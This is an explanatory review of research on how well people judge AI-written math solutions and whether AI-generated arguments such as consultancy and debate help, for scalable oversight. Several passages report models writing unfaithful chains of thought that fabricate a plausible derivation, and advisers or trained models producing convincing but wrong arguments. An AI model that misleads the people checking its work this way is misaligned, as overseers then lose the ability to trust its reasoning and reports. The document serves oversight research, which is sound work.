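# How well people judge AI-written mathematical solutions, and whether AI-generated arguments help

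## The question and a single trial of the experiment

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. For a word problem about the cost of painting a room, the model might write the area of the walls, then the number of tins of paint, then the total cost. Models solve multi-step problems more often when they write out such steps, and readers can check the steps. A solution consists of the chain of thought and the final answer. A judge is whoever decides whether the solution is correct, and a model judge is a language model in that role.

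Checking mathematics takes time and skill, and a judge may not have enough of either. Researchers have therefore tried giving judges arguments, which a model writes separately from the solution and which give reasons to accept or reject it. Few experiments have tested whether people judge mathematical solutions better after reading such arguments. Many experiments include only two of the three elements (human judges, mathematics and generated arguments), so their results can only be applied to the full combination by inference.

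A model's chain of thought may omit or distort information that influenced its answer, according to *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026). *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews several studies with similar findings. In one, the AI company Anthropic traced the internal workings of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had made up a plausible derivation to support a given answer. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates explainability, which concerns how the model actually reasoned, from legibility, which is how easily a reader can tell from a solution whether it is correct. A solution can have either property without the other. Someone judging a mathematical solution needs only legibility, so it matters less to them whether the text reflects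 how the model computed its answer.

Some judges are annotators, whom developers pay to label solutions for training a model. Others are graders, such as teachers. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists both teachers and students among the people who have to understand and check such text. The rest are ordinary users. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) notes that compilers and similar tools help correct a model's mistakes in code, but in most other fields people have to do the checking without such tools.

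Most of the experiments come from research on scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The goal is to find a way of producing labels, rewards or critiques that stays reliable once a model matches or surpasses its supervisors.

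### One trial

Suppose that an annotator has a minute or so to judge this:

> *Problem.* Pens come in packs of 12 at $9 a pack. Maya needs 40 pens. How much does she pay?
>
> *Solution.* Step 1: 40 / 12 = 3.33 packs. Step 2: 3.33 × 9 = $30. The answer is $30.

The right answer is $36. Three packs hold only 36 pens, so Maya has to buy a fourth, and 4 × 9 = 36. The arithmetic in the solution is fine apart from some harmless rounding, but the answer is wrong because Maya can't buy a third of a pack.

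The annotator reads an argument before giving a verdict. An argument for accepting the solution might be that a second method confirms the answer, since a pack of 12 at $9 works out to 75 cents a pen, and 40 pens at that price cost $30. An argument for rejecting it might be that the shop sells only whole packs, so Maya needs four and pays $36.

The argument for acceptance contains no false calculation, but its 75-cent check, which looks independent, repeats the solution's mistake. Dividing 40 by 12 and multiplying by 9 gives the same result as dividing 9 by 12 and multiplying by 40, and both include the price of a third of a pack in Maya's total. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical treatment of people checking a model's claims, distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The 75-cent check is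 an example of the first kind of failure, because an annotator can perform it correctly and still accept a wrong solution.

The experimenter compares the verdict with the known answer, and repeats this with many solutions and judges. Some of the solutions have to be correct, or a judge who rejected everything would get a perfect score. To measure the argument's effect, the experimenter also needs verdicts made without it, either from a separate group of judges or from the same judges before they read it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each human judge chose between two statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then read AI-generated arguments and did both again. The statements were about science and technology, not mathematics.

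### What the judge has to decide

An experimenter who asks "Is this correct?" may want to know whether the final answer is right, whether the reasoning is valid, or which step fails first. In the pen solution, the final answer is wrong and the reasoning is invalid. But a solution can also reach the right answer by invalid steps, as this one would have if the model had multiplied 9 by 4 because "Maya" has four letters.

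The third question is hard to answer even in this example. One careful judge could say that step 1 is wrong because the model should have rounded up to 4 packs. Another could say that 3.33 is the correct quotient and that the error is in step 2, which prices a fraction of a pack. An experimenter who scores judges on locating the error has to decide beforehand which answers to accept.

Researchers have asked judges different questions about a solution. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, asked students only whether the proposed answer was correct. Kirchner and colleagues told their paid annotators to assess the validity of the whole solution, but the program that determined correctness compared only final answers. An annotator who rejected a solution because of a bad step would therefore be marked wrong if the final answer was right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues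 (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked for a grade from 0 to 3 that took the reasoning into account, and treated anything below 3 as a rejection. Zhou and colleagues asked for a verdict and, if it was "incorrect", the exact step where the error occurred. All four studies had people judge mathematics, and none added a separate argument for or against the solution.

The third question also has a standard format. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, requires either the position of the first wrong sentence or a statement that the solution is fully correct. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) uses the same protocol with a model as the annotator.

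An accuracy figure means little unless we know which question people were answering. Someone guessing between "correct" and "incorrect" will be right half the time if half the solutions are wrong. Someone guessing which of the four to seven steps in Zhou and colleagues' solutions is faulty will be right much less often, so 75% accuracy is further above chance on that question.

### The kinds of help

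The least help a model can give is a verdict without reasons, such as the word "incorrect" beside the pen solution. Including this in an experiment shows what reasons add. If judges do as well with the verdict alone as with a paragraph of explanation, they may just be accepting the model's verdict in both cases.

A critique is an argument that claims to identify a specific error, for instance that step 2 includes the price of a third of a pack. An argument can give an excellent reason to reject the solution without being a critique. For example, pointing out that no whole number of packs costs $30, because $30 is not a multiple of $9, still leaves the judge to find the faulty step. A critique can also claim an error where there is none.

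In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one verdict, and in many versions the judge can question it. The experimenter assigns the verdict at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. An annotator in the pen trial would have an even chance of reading only the 75-cent argument. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain this random assignment as a worst case for training on human feedback, where the feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also concede that it makes consultancy easy to beat.

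Open consultancy drops the random assignment and has the adviser argue for the answer it chose itself. This is more realistic, but it also changes the score a judge can get without checking anything. On the group of tasks that includes grade-school mathematics, the consultant in Kenton and colleagues' study chose the correct answer to 84% of the questions, so a judge who always agreed would score 84% in open consultancy and 50% in the assigned kind. (The judges in that study were models, not people.) Papers also use these terms differently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), "consultancy" doesn't force the consultant to defend false answers, and the critic in the corresponding debate is closer to a verifier than to an advocate.

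In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite verdicts, in one round or several. The annotator would read about the 75 cents and the whole packs, and would have to decide which consideration settles the question. Bowman and colleagues note that a debater on the wrong side is pushed to find the most compelling evidence for a wrong answer. They consider this useful for research, because even a normally helpful model then behaves like a capable and misleading one. It also means that some of the advice the judge receives is bound to be bad.

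### Why mathematics, and the trouble with it

Oversight experiments are difficult because someone has to know the correct answers. Bowman and colleagues address this with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model is more capable at the task than the participants but less capable than a group of experts. The experts take no part until the end, when they assess how the participants did. If a dataset comes with reliable answers, those can replace the experts. Mathematics has many such datasets. The usual choice is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems much like the one about Maya, and a short program can compare a model's final answer with the key. By contrast, Carro and colleagues had to write their hundred pairs of true and false statements by hand.

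A mathematical problem is also self-contained. The page contains everything the annotator needs to judge the pen solution, except the common knowledge that shops do not split packs.

That same property makes mathematics awkward, because a judge can ignore the solution, work the problem out, get $36, and reject $30 without reading any of the steps. Sun and colleagues call this independent solving, as opposed to step tracing, in their analysis of how model judges grade. People can do it too. The verdict is then correct, but it doesn't show whether the solution was legible or the argument useful. Independent solving can also produce a wrong verdict, because a judge who makes the same mistake as the model gets $30 and accepts the solution with confidence.

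Zhu and colleagues' results suggest how far this can go. Nineteen undergraduates judged model answers to problems from MATH500, a set of competition-level questions, without scratch paper or calculators. For half the items they saw the problem and the proposed answer alone, and for the other half they saw the model's steps as well. They were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with the steps. With eight items per student in each condition, the difference comes to about four judgements out of 152, far too few to show that the steps did harm. But there is no sign that they helped. The students were a selected group, since Zhu and colleagues had admitted only those who did well on a screening test of the same kind, and weaker students might have needed the steps more. (The answer-only condition is not a bare verdict in the sense above. The students saw what the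 model had answered, and no opinion on whether the answer was right.)

Experimenters try to discourage people from solving the problems themselves. Kirchner and colleagues gave annotators 45 seconds per solution, banned calculators and scratch paper, and told the annotators that they did not need to solve the problem. This probably works for long problems. But a person can still see at a glance that Maya needs four packs, and an argument can't help them judge a solution to a problem that easy.

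### Information gaps and reasoning gaps

An adviser can have an advantage over the judge because it has seen facts or a text that the judge has not (an information gap), or because it reasons better about the same material (a reasoning gap). The pen trial involves a reasoning gap. It would involve an information gap if "packs may be split on request, at 75 cents a pen" were printed on a sign that only the adviser could read. The right answer would then be $30, and an annotator who hadn't seen the sign would have no way to work that out.

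Much of the debate literature relies on information gaps. In the usual set-up, the advisers can read the story or article that the question is about, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Kenton and colleagues tested tasks of this kind as well as tasks without a hidden text, such as GSM8K. Their model judges generally did better with debate than without help when the text was hidden, but gained little or nothing on the other tasks.

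There are good reasons to expect such a difference. A judge who hasn't read the article is close to guessing, so almost any true quotation helps, while a judge of mathematics may already be right four times out of five. Quotations were also easy to trust, because Kenton and colleagues' judges had a tool that confirmed whether a quoted passage appeared in the article. No comparable tool confirms that "40 pens at 75 cents cost $30" is the relevant calculation. To see that it isn't, the judge has to use the same ability the argument was supposed to supplement.

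Some of this does not count against arguments in mathematics. An adviser can mislead by leaving things out when the text is hidden, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of people's errors in earlier consultancy experiments to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. The adviser in the pen trial can't do this, because anyone can read about the packs of 12 in the problem. Success with hidden texts is therefore weak evidence that arguments will help people check solutions, and failure would not show that they can't help.

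Some experiments fall between an information gap and a reasoning gap. Carro and colleagues gave their advisers no private text, but most participants would know little about the subjects, such as mirror life or the history of supersonic aircraft, and the advising model, Claude Opus 4.5, could draw on what it had learned in training. This is closer to an information gap, since a participant could not have worked out American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s by reasoning alone.

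## Choosing the solutions and establishing which are wrong

The pen trial works because anyone can confirm that four packs cost $36. An experimenter needs dozens or hundreds of such solutions, some correct and some wrong, and a reliable record of which are wrong. The wrong solutions can contain mistakes that a model made unprompted (natural errors) or mistakes that the experimenter added to correct solutions (inserted errors).

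Most of the researchers who built the datasets below then tested models as judges. The datasets supply the mathematics for an experiment with people, but most don't include AI-generated arguments.

### Natural and inserted errors

Natural errors are the ones that annotators and users meet, so results from them carry over easily to real model output, but they are awkward to collect. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 result in which GPT-4 answered 97% of GSM8K's problems correctly. At that rate, a thousand problems yield about thirty wrong solutions, and someone still has to find the mistake in each. Experimenters can get more wrong solutions by using a weaker model, whose mistakes current models may no longer make, or harder problems, which fewer people can check.

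Natural errors also come with clues unrelated to the mathematics, such as the length of the solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, solutions averaged 8.6 steps if they contained an error and 7.4 if they didn't. A judge could probably beat chance by distrusting long solutions, without following any of the reasoning.

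Experimenters who insert an error into a correct solution know where the mistake is and what kind it is. They can also give the correct version to one group of judges and the spoiled version to another, which keeps the problem, the style and (usually) the length the same. Li and colleagues made 1,800 spoiled solutions by giving GPT-4 correct solutions to problems from GSM8K and from MathQA, a multiple-choice set, and telling it to change one randomly chosen step according to a rule. The mistake carried through to later steps that used the changed value. The researchers then dropped any solution whose final answer was still right. Evaluators checked 180 of the results and found that 92.5% met the requirements.

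Inserted errors are less realistic, because the surrounding text comes from a correct solution and may reveal the error. In one of the worked examples that Li and colleagues wrote for GPT-4 to imitate, the spoiled solution gives the length of a trip as 0.4 hours and, in the next line, as 0.2 hours. Another gives a total of 168 minutes but shows the figures adding up to 188. A judge who notices the contradiction will reject the solution without finding the error the experimenter intended. In the pen solution, by contrast, nothing contradicts the third of a pack, because the whole calculation rests on the same misunderstanding.

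Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) present *FindTheFlaws*, a group of five datasets with annotated errors. They concede that inserting flaws is always somewhat artificial and that a deceptive model might produce a different mix of flaws. For one dataset, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, they hired experts, most with doctorates, to make GPT-4's deliberately flawed solutions subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts.

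An experimenter can also keep natural errors and select the difficult ones. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* for PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 labels on individual solution steps. They preferred to show their labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which reached a wrong final answer but got a high score from their best reward model (a model trained to score solutions). The sample therefore leans towards mistakes that the reward model missed, and people may or may not miss them too. Kirchner and colleagues went further and trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions.

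### Kinds of error

An experimenter who inserts errors into solutions has to decide which kinds to use. Li and colleagues drew nine kinds from earlier research and practical examples. Most of their illustrations insert an error into the same GSM8K solution. In that problem, Tony's shop is 4 miles away, and he walks there on Sunday at 2 miles an hour and runs there on Tuesday and Thursday at 10 miles an hour. His average trip takes (120 + 24 + 24) / 3 = 56 minutes.

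| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The expression is right and the result is wrong | 168 / 3 = 55 |
| Counting | The solver miscounts something | Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday make two days |
| Context value | A number differs from the one in the problem | Tony runs at 20 miles an hour |
| Hallucination | The solver adds a fact that is not in the problem | Congestion on Tuesday costs 20 minutes |
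| Unit conversion | The solver converts units wrongly | Two hours are 2 × 50 = 100 minutes |
| Operator | One operation replaces another | 168 + 3 = 171 |
| Formula confusion | The formula belongs to a different situation | The area of a doorway is 3 + 7 + 3 + 7 (another problem) |
| Missing step | The solver leaves out a necessary step | 2 hours + 24 minutes + 24 minutes = 50 |
| Contradictory step | A step misquotes an earlier result | The 120 minutes for Sunday become 140 |

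These errors require different checks. A judge has to look back at the problem to catch the wrong running speed, but only has to redo one division to catch 168 / 3 = 55. To catch a contradictory step, the judge has to compare two lines. To catch a missing step, the judge has to think of something that is not on the page, such as rounding 3.33 up to 4, which the solver never does in the pen solution.

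GPT-4 had the most trouble judging solutions with calculation errors. It noticed that something was wrong in 68% of them, compared with at least 93% of the solutions with any other type of error. Every solution in the dataset contains an error, so these figures don't measure how often GPT-4 would reject a correct one. There is no reason to expect the same order of difficulty in people, since they can check a quotient with a calculator but have no routine method for finding a missing step.

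The nine types work well for inserted errors because the experimenter picks the type beforehand. Natural errors are harder to sort. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators four broad headings (mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors) but did not ask them to assign each mistake to one, because they thought deliberate categorisation was intractable. The pen error could count as a completeness error, because the rounding is missing, or as a conceptual error, because shops don't sell a third of a pack.

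### Matching the final answer

The cheapest way to establish which solutions are wrong is to compare the final answer with a key. It fails when a solver reaches the right answer by an invalid step, as in this version of the pen solution:

> Step 1: 40 / 12 = 3.33, which rounds down to 3 packs. Step 2: Add one pack as a spare, which makes 4. Step 3: 4 × 9 = $36. The answer is $36.

Three packs leave Maya four pens short, and nothing in the problem calls for a spare. The two mistakes cancel, so a program that compares only final answers will record the solution as correct. Rounding down and adding one gives the right number of packs whenever the number of pens is not a multiple of 12, but for 48 pens it gives five packs when Maya needs only four. A judge who notices the mistakes and rejects the solution will lose a mark, because the key is based only on the final answer.

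Zheng and colleagues measured how often solutions with the right final answer contain a faulty step. They took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers and had experts look for the earliest error in each. Of the GSM8K solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step. The share rose with difficulty and exceeded half on Omni-MATH. The second column of figures below, calculated from these shares, gives the score that a judge who assessed every step perfectly would get if the experimenter marked the verdicts by final answer and half of the final answers were wrong.

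| Problems | Right answers with a faulty step | Best score for a perfect judge of steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 98.3% |
| MATH (competition) | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 90.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 83.9% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 74.1% |

On Omni-MATH, for example, a perfect judge would reject all 500 solutions with wrong answers and 259 of those with right answers. Those 259 rejections count as mistakes under the answer key, so the judge would score 741 out of 1,000. The solutions came from Qwen and LLaMA models from 2024 or earlier, and the shares could differ for current models.

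Whether this matters depends on what the experimenter asks. If the question is only whether the final answer is right, as it was for Zhu and colleagues' students, an answer key is the proper standard and the spare pack is irrelevant. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, annotators assessed the reasoning, but a program marked them on the answer. This mismatch probably made little difference, because the problems were at grade-school level.

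### Labelling the steps

Someone has to read a solution to find out whether its reasoning is valid. Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea). The resulting dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Many of these solutions break off at the first error, which limits the dataset's use for testing judges. Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions in its test set.

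One person may mislabel a solution, so researchers usually have several people label it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) used at least three annotators and took the majority label. The solutions were written step by step by PaLM 2 for five kinds of task, of which only multistep arithmetic is mathematics. The annotators labelled 300 solutions for each of four tasks, including arithmetic, and a program labelled the fifth. In each set of 300, the researchers included 255 solutions (85%) with wrong final answers, to get as many mistakes as possible for the money they spent. A judge who rejected every solution would therefore be right about 85% of the final answers. The annotators had guidelines but no special expertise, and they stopped at the first step they thought was wrong.

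The annotators agreed almost perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.984 for arithmetic and between 0.979 and 0.998 across the four tasks. Agreement was this high partly because Tyen and colleagues had picked tasks in which mistakes were likely to be unambiguous.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. In the arithmetic set, 255 solutions had wrong answers, but the annotators found mistakes in only 238. So they found no mistake in at least 17 solutions with wrong answers, nearly 6% of the set. Perhaps most of the annotators overlooked the same slip, or perhaps the program, which required an exact match, rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. In the logical deduction set, the annotators found mistakes in 294 solutions, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from faulty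 reasoning.

Agreement is much harder to get on difficult mathematics. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise and required them to pass an examination first. The annotators still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution. They lost about 30% of the solutions during annotation, nearly all for this reason.

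The first three experts agreed on the location of the error in 66.7% of the faulty GSM8K solutions that were kept and 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH. For solutions without errors, they agreed on 95.9% and 80.1% respectively. These percentages exclude the discarded solutions. If those are included, they probably agreed on only about half of the solutions they read.

Discarding solutions that experts disagree about gives reliable labels, but it also makes the dataset easier to judge than real model output. Ordinary judges are likely to need the most help with the discarded solutions, and an experiment that excludes these can't show whether arguments help people judge them.

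### Where the first error is

Many of these disagreements are about which step is wrong. Annotators usually stop at the first error because later steps are hard to classify. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solver who writes x = 2 when x should be 3, then does correct algebra with the wrong value. The later steps could be called right because the algebra is valid, or wrong because the value is. But the location of the first error can be just as debatable, and researchers define "first error" differently.

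*AutoPRM* (2024) had annotators look for the first "significant error", meaning a step with incorrect reasoning or one that puts the correct solution out of reach unless the solver revises that step. By this definition, the error in the original pen solution is in step 2, because the solver could still have rounded up after step 1. A labeller working for Lightman and colleagues could reasonably call step 1 neutral because it is subtly misleading. An expert working for Zheng and colleagues could mark step 1 as the error, since their list includes missing conditions and unwarranted assumptions, but could just as reasonably mark step 2.

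*VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several fields besides mathematics, labels a step BAD if it takes extensive effort to verify, even if it is correct. The label mixes correctness with legibility, so someone who wants to study the two separately can't use it as ground truth. A later step that corrects an earlier mistake can still be labelled GOOD, so a solution with one bad step may recover completely, whereas ProcessBench's protocol records it as faulty from that step on.

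Omissions are the hardest errors to locate because they don't clearly belong to any one step. In the Tony example, Li and colleagues place the error at the step where the solver adds hours to minutes. But their rules also allow GPT-4 to delete the last step of a solution and present the intermediate result as the answer. Every remaining step is then correct, so there is no wrong step for a judge who must identify one.

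The way a solution is divided into steps also affects whether people can disagree about which step is wrong. If the pen solution were a single line, 40 / 12 × 9 = $30, there would be only one step to dispute. Models break lines inconsistently, so Zheng and colleagues had another model re-divide the solutions into logically complete steps.

Recchia and colleagues tried to measure this ambiguity for a set they adapted from TheoremQA, a collection of questions that require theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering, computer science and finance. GPT-4 had inserted the errors, and the researchers had checked and corrected each one by hand. Ideally, a second group of experts would then have located the errors independently, but that was too expensive, so they used a model instead. In *FindTheFlaws*, the later version of the work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 both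 the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the recorded one for 90.5% of the 95 items.

No human took the test behind this figure, so it doesn't measure how well experts find the errors, although the charts in both versions call it an expert baseline. o3 also had the correct solution, which a judge would not have, and another model decided which descriptions matched. The figure does suggest that about one item in ten has a first error that two careful readers might place or describe differently. Making an error harder to notice also seems to make it harder to agree on where it is. The match rate fell to 78.5% for the science questions, where the experts had made the errors subtle, even though Recchia and colleagues had asked them for a clear and unambiguous first error.

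### Wrong labels and the best possible score

A judge can't score 100% if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, scattered at random, and that a judge's true accuracy is *a*. The judge gets a mark for being right where the label is right, and also for being wrong where the label is wrong:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A perfect judge (*a* = 1) scores 1 − *e*, which is 95% if 5% of the labels are wrong. At that error rate, a judge who is actually right 80% of the time scores 77%, and one who is actually right 85% of the time scores 81.5%. Random mislabelling therefore makes an argument look slightly less helpful than it is, because a five-point gain in accuracy appears as a gain of 4.5 points.

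Mistakes in an answer key, however, are systematic and do more damage than random ones. When the key is wrong, correct solutions are marked wrong, and the better the model, the larger the share of these cases among its supposed errors. If a model solves 97% of a thousand GSM8K problems and the key is wrong for ten, the model makes about 30 real mistakes and about 10 of its correct solutions are also marked wrong. A quarter of the "wrong" solutions are therefore correct. If the experimenter combines these 40 with 40 properly labelled correct solutions, a perfect judge scores 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

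The errors also bias the results in one direction, because all ten marks that the perfect judge loses look like cases of accepting a wrong solution. If the judge has read an argument that correctly defends one of those solutions, the experimenter will conclude that the argument misled the judge.

It is hard to say how often answer keys are wrong. Zheng and colleagues found a few solutions (under 1%) in which the experts saw no error although the final answer disagreed with the reference. Most were for olympiad problems, which suggests that GSM8K's key is better than the others. But these disagreements could come from wrong keys or from errors the experts missed, and the experts could see the reference solutions, which probably made them more inclined to trust the key. The problem is clearer in other collections. Li and colleagues described MathQA's original annotations as considerably noisy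 and replaced them with solutions written by GPT-3.5. For TheoremQA, Recchia and colleagues report that a validator who answered twenty random questions agreed with the key on nineteen, but the sample is too small to show much more than that the key is mostly right.

In the GSM8K example, an experimenter could remove most of the problem by rechecking the 40 supposedly wrong solutions by hand. Rechecking the other 960 would help much less.

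### Harder mathematics

When a strong model solves problems as easy as GSM8K's, almost the only errors available to study are rare slips, mistakes in the answer key and errors the experimenter inserts. Harder problems produce more natural errors, but every way of establishing ground truth then takes more work. In the clearest example, ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues ended up with 3,400 labelled solutions after losing 30%, so they must have started with nearly 4,900. At three experts per solution, that is more than 14,000 expert readings. Ordinary people shown the olympiad solutions without a reference solution would face a task on which specialists often disagreed even when they had one.

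Recchia and colleagues' TheoremQA set is a cheaper alternative. It contains 95 solutions to university-level questions, each in a correct and a flawed version, with the error located and explained. They started from the 187 TheoremQA questions that came with detailed solutions and removed about half during manual review, because the original data contained mistakes, the explanation was too thin to verify, or GPT-4 had failed to insert a sensible error. Four of the remaining flawed solutions still reach the correct final answer. Only part of the set is mathematics in the narrow sense, so an experiment limited to mathematics would have fewer than 95 pairs.

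The models that Recchia and colleagues tested in 2025 had more trouble with correct solutions than with spoiled ones. OpenAI's o3-mini, the most accurate of the five, rejected 99% of the spoiled solutions but also 23% of the correct ones, and the other four rejected between 29% and 47% of the correct ones. The prompt told the models to look for subtle errors, which may have made them overcritical. The correct solutions, which come from short expert explanations, may also have seemed to be missing steps. If so, human judges might reject them for the same reason, and an argument that pointed out a gap would be persuasive and partly justified but counted as wrong, because the solution is labelled correct.

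Only the programming problems in FindTheFlaws come with model-written arguments for and against each solution. Anyone running the experiment on the TheoremQA pairs or ProcessBench has to generate the arguments first.

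## Scoring the judgements

An experimenter who knows which solutions are wrong can sort every verdict into one of four outcomes. A judge can reject a wrong solution (a hit), accept a wrong one (a miss), reject a correct one (a false alarm) or accept a correct one. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong solutions that judges reject, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct solutions they reject. Papers on AI advice sometimes use these terms differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice.

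Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It depends on *H* and *F*, but also on the base rate *b*, the share of solutions that are wrong:

accuracy = *bH* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*)

Balanced accuracy gives wrong and correct solutions equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = (*H* + 1 − *F*) / 2

Notes from the University of Birmingham give the same quantity as 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)/2. Judges who reject wrong and correct solutions at the same rate have *H* = *F*, so they always score 50%.

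Suppose one group of judges works unaided and another reads an argument with each solution. The aided judges catch more of the wrong solutions but also reject more of the correct ones.

| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 90% of solutions are wrong | 62% | 78% |
| Accuracy if 10% of solutions are wrong | 78% | 62% |

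If 90% of the solutions are wrong, the argument seems to raise accuracy by 16 points. If only 10% are wrong, it seems to lower accuracy by 16 points, even though the same judges behave in the same way. The argument only made judges more likely to reject solutions, and neither change in accuracy shows that it helped them tell wrong solutions from correct ones. When 90% are wrong, judges would do better still by rejecting everything, which scores 90%. Some studies do have base rates this high. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used 450 wrong solutions and 50 correct ones.

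### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a judge can tell wrong solutions from correct ones and how readily the judge rejects solutions in general. In the theory, each solution looks wrong to the judge to some degree, and the judge rejects it if that degree passes a threshold. Wrong solutions look worse on average, but some correct ones look bad and some wrong ones look fine. A judge who lowers the threshold will therefore catch more wrong solutions but also reject more correct ones.

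If the impressions in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and both curves have the same width, two numbers describe the judge:

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* takes a proportion and gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the area under the bell curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so *z*(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean, so *z*(0.84) is about 1.

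Sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a judge who can't tell wrong solutions from correct ones. The criterion, *c*, is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two averages. A judge with a positive *c* is reluctant to reject, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls conservative, and one with a negative *c* rejects readily.

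For the unaided judges, *z*(0.60) = 0.253 and *z*(0.20) = −0.842, so *d'* = 1.095 and *c* = 0.29. For the aided judges, *z*(0.80) = 0.842 and *z*(0.40) = −0.253, so *d'* is again 1.095, and the argument changes only the criterion, *c*, which falls to −0.29.

A lower criterion may still be useful, because the aided judges do better than the unaided ones if accepting a wrong solution is twice as bad as rejecting a correct one. But the experimenter could probably have got the same improvement by telling the unaided judges to be stricter, without generating any arguments.

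Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift of this kind in an experiment that didn't involve mathematics. Five language models audited 19 restaurant recommendations, some of which came with a template-written account of how carefully someone had checked them. When the reviews supplied as evidence didn't name the restaurant they described, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most elaborate one. The models caught nearly all the errors throughout, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity rose from 2.42 to 2.68, and the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The sensitivity figures are uncertain because they depend heavily on a statistical correction when hit rates are so close to 100%.

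Chen and colleagues also calculated the effect of a similar shift on 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. A detailed account prevents 7 misses and causes 105 extra false alarms, so it is worth having only if a miss does at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

An intervention can also improve sensitivity. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were trained to tell AI-generated images from real ones. After training, *d'* rose by 0.36 and the criterion barely moved. The improvement was therefore not just a greater tendency to answer "AI", which the training could have encouraged by showing 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. The experiment did not involve mathematics or arguments, but an argument that helped people check solutions would have to produce the same pattern.

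### Limits of these measures

The formulas for *d'* and *c* assume two normal distributions of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that *d'* will vary with the criterion if this assumption is false, and that it can't be tested with yes-or-no verdicts alone. It can be tested with ratings, because each cut-off for rejection gives its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. A grade from 0 to 3, like the one Sun and colleagues used, has three such cut-offs. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the chance that a judge who saw one wrong and one correct solution side by side would pick the wrong one. For a *d'* of 1.095, that chance is 78%.

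Balanced accuracy corrects for the base rate but still depends on the judge's criterion. In the worked example, it is 70% under both criteria because they are equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides. A very cautious judge with the same sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 2% would have a hit rate of only 17% and a balanced accuracy of 57%.

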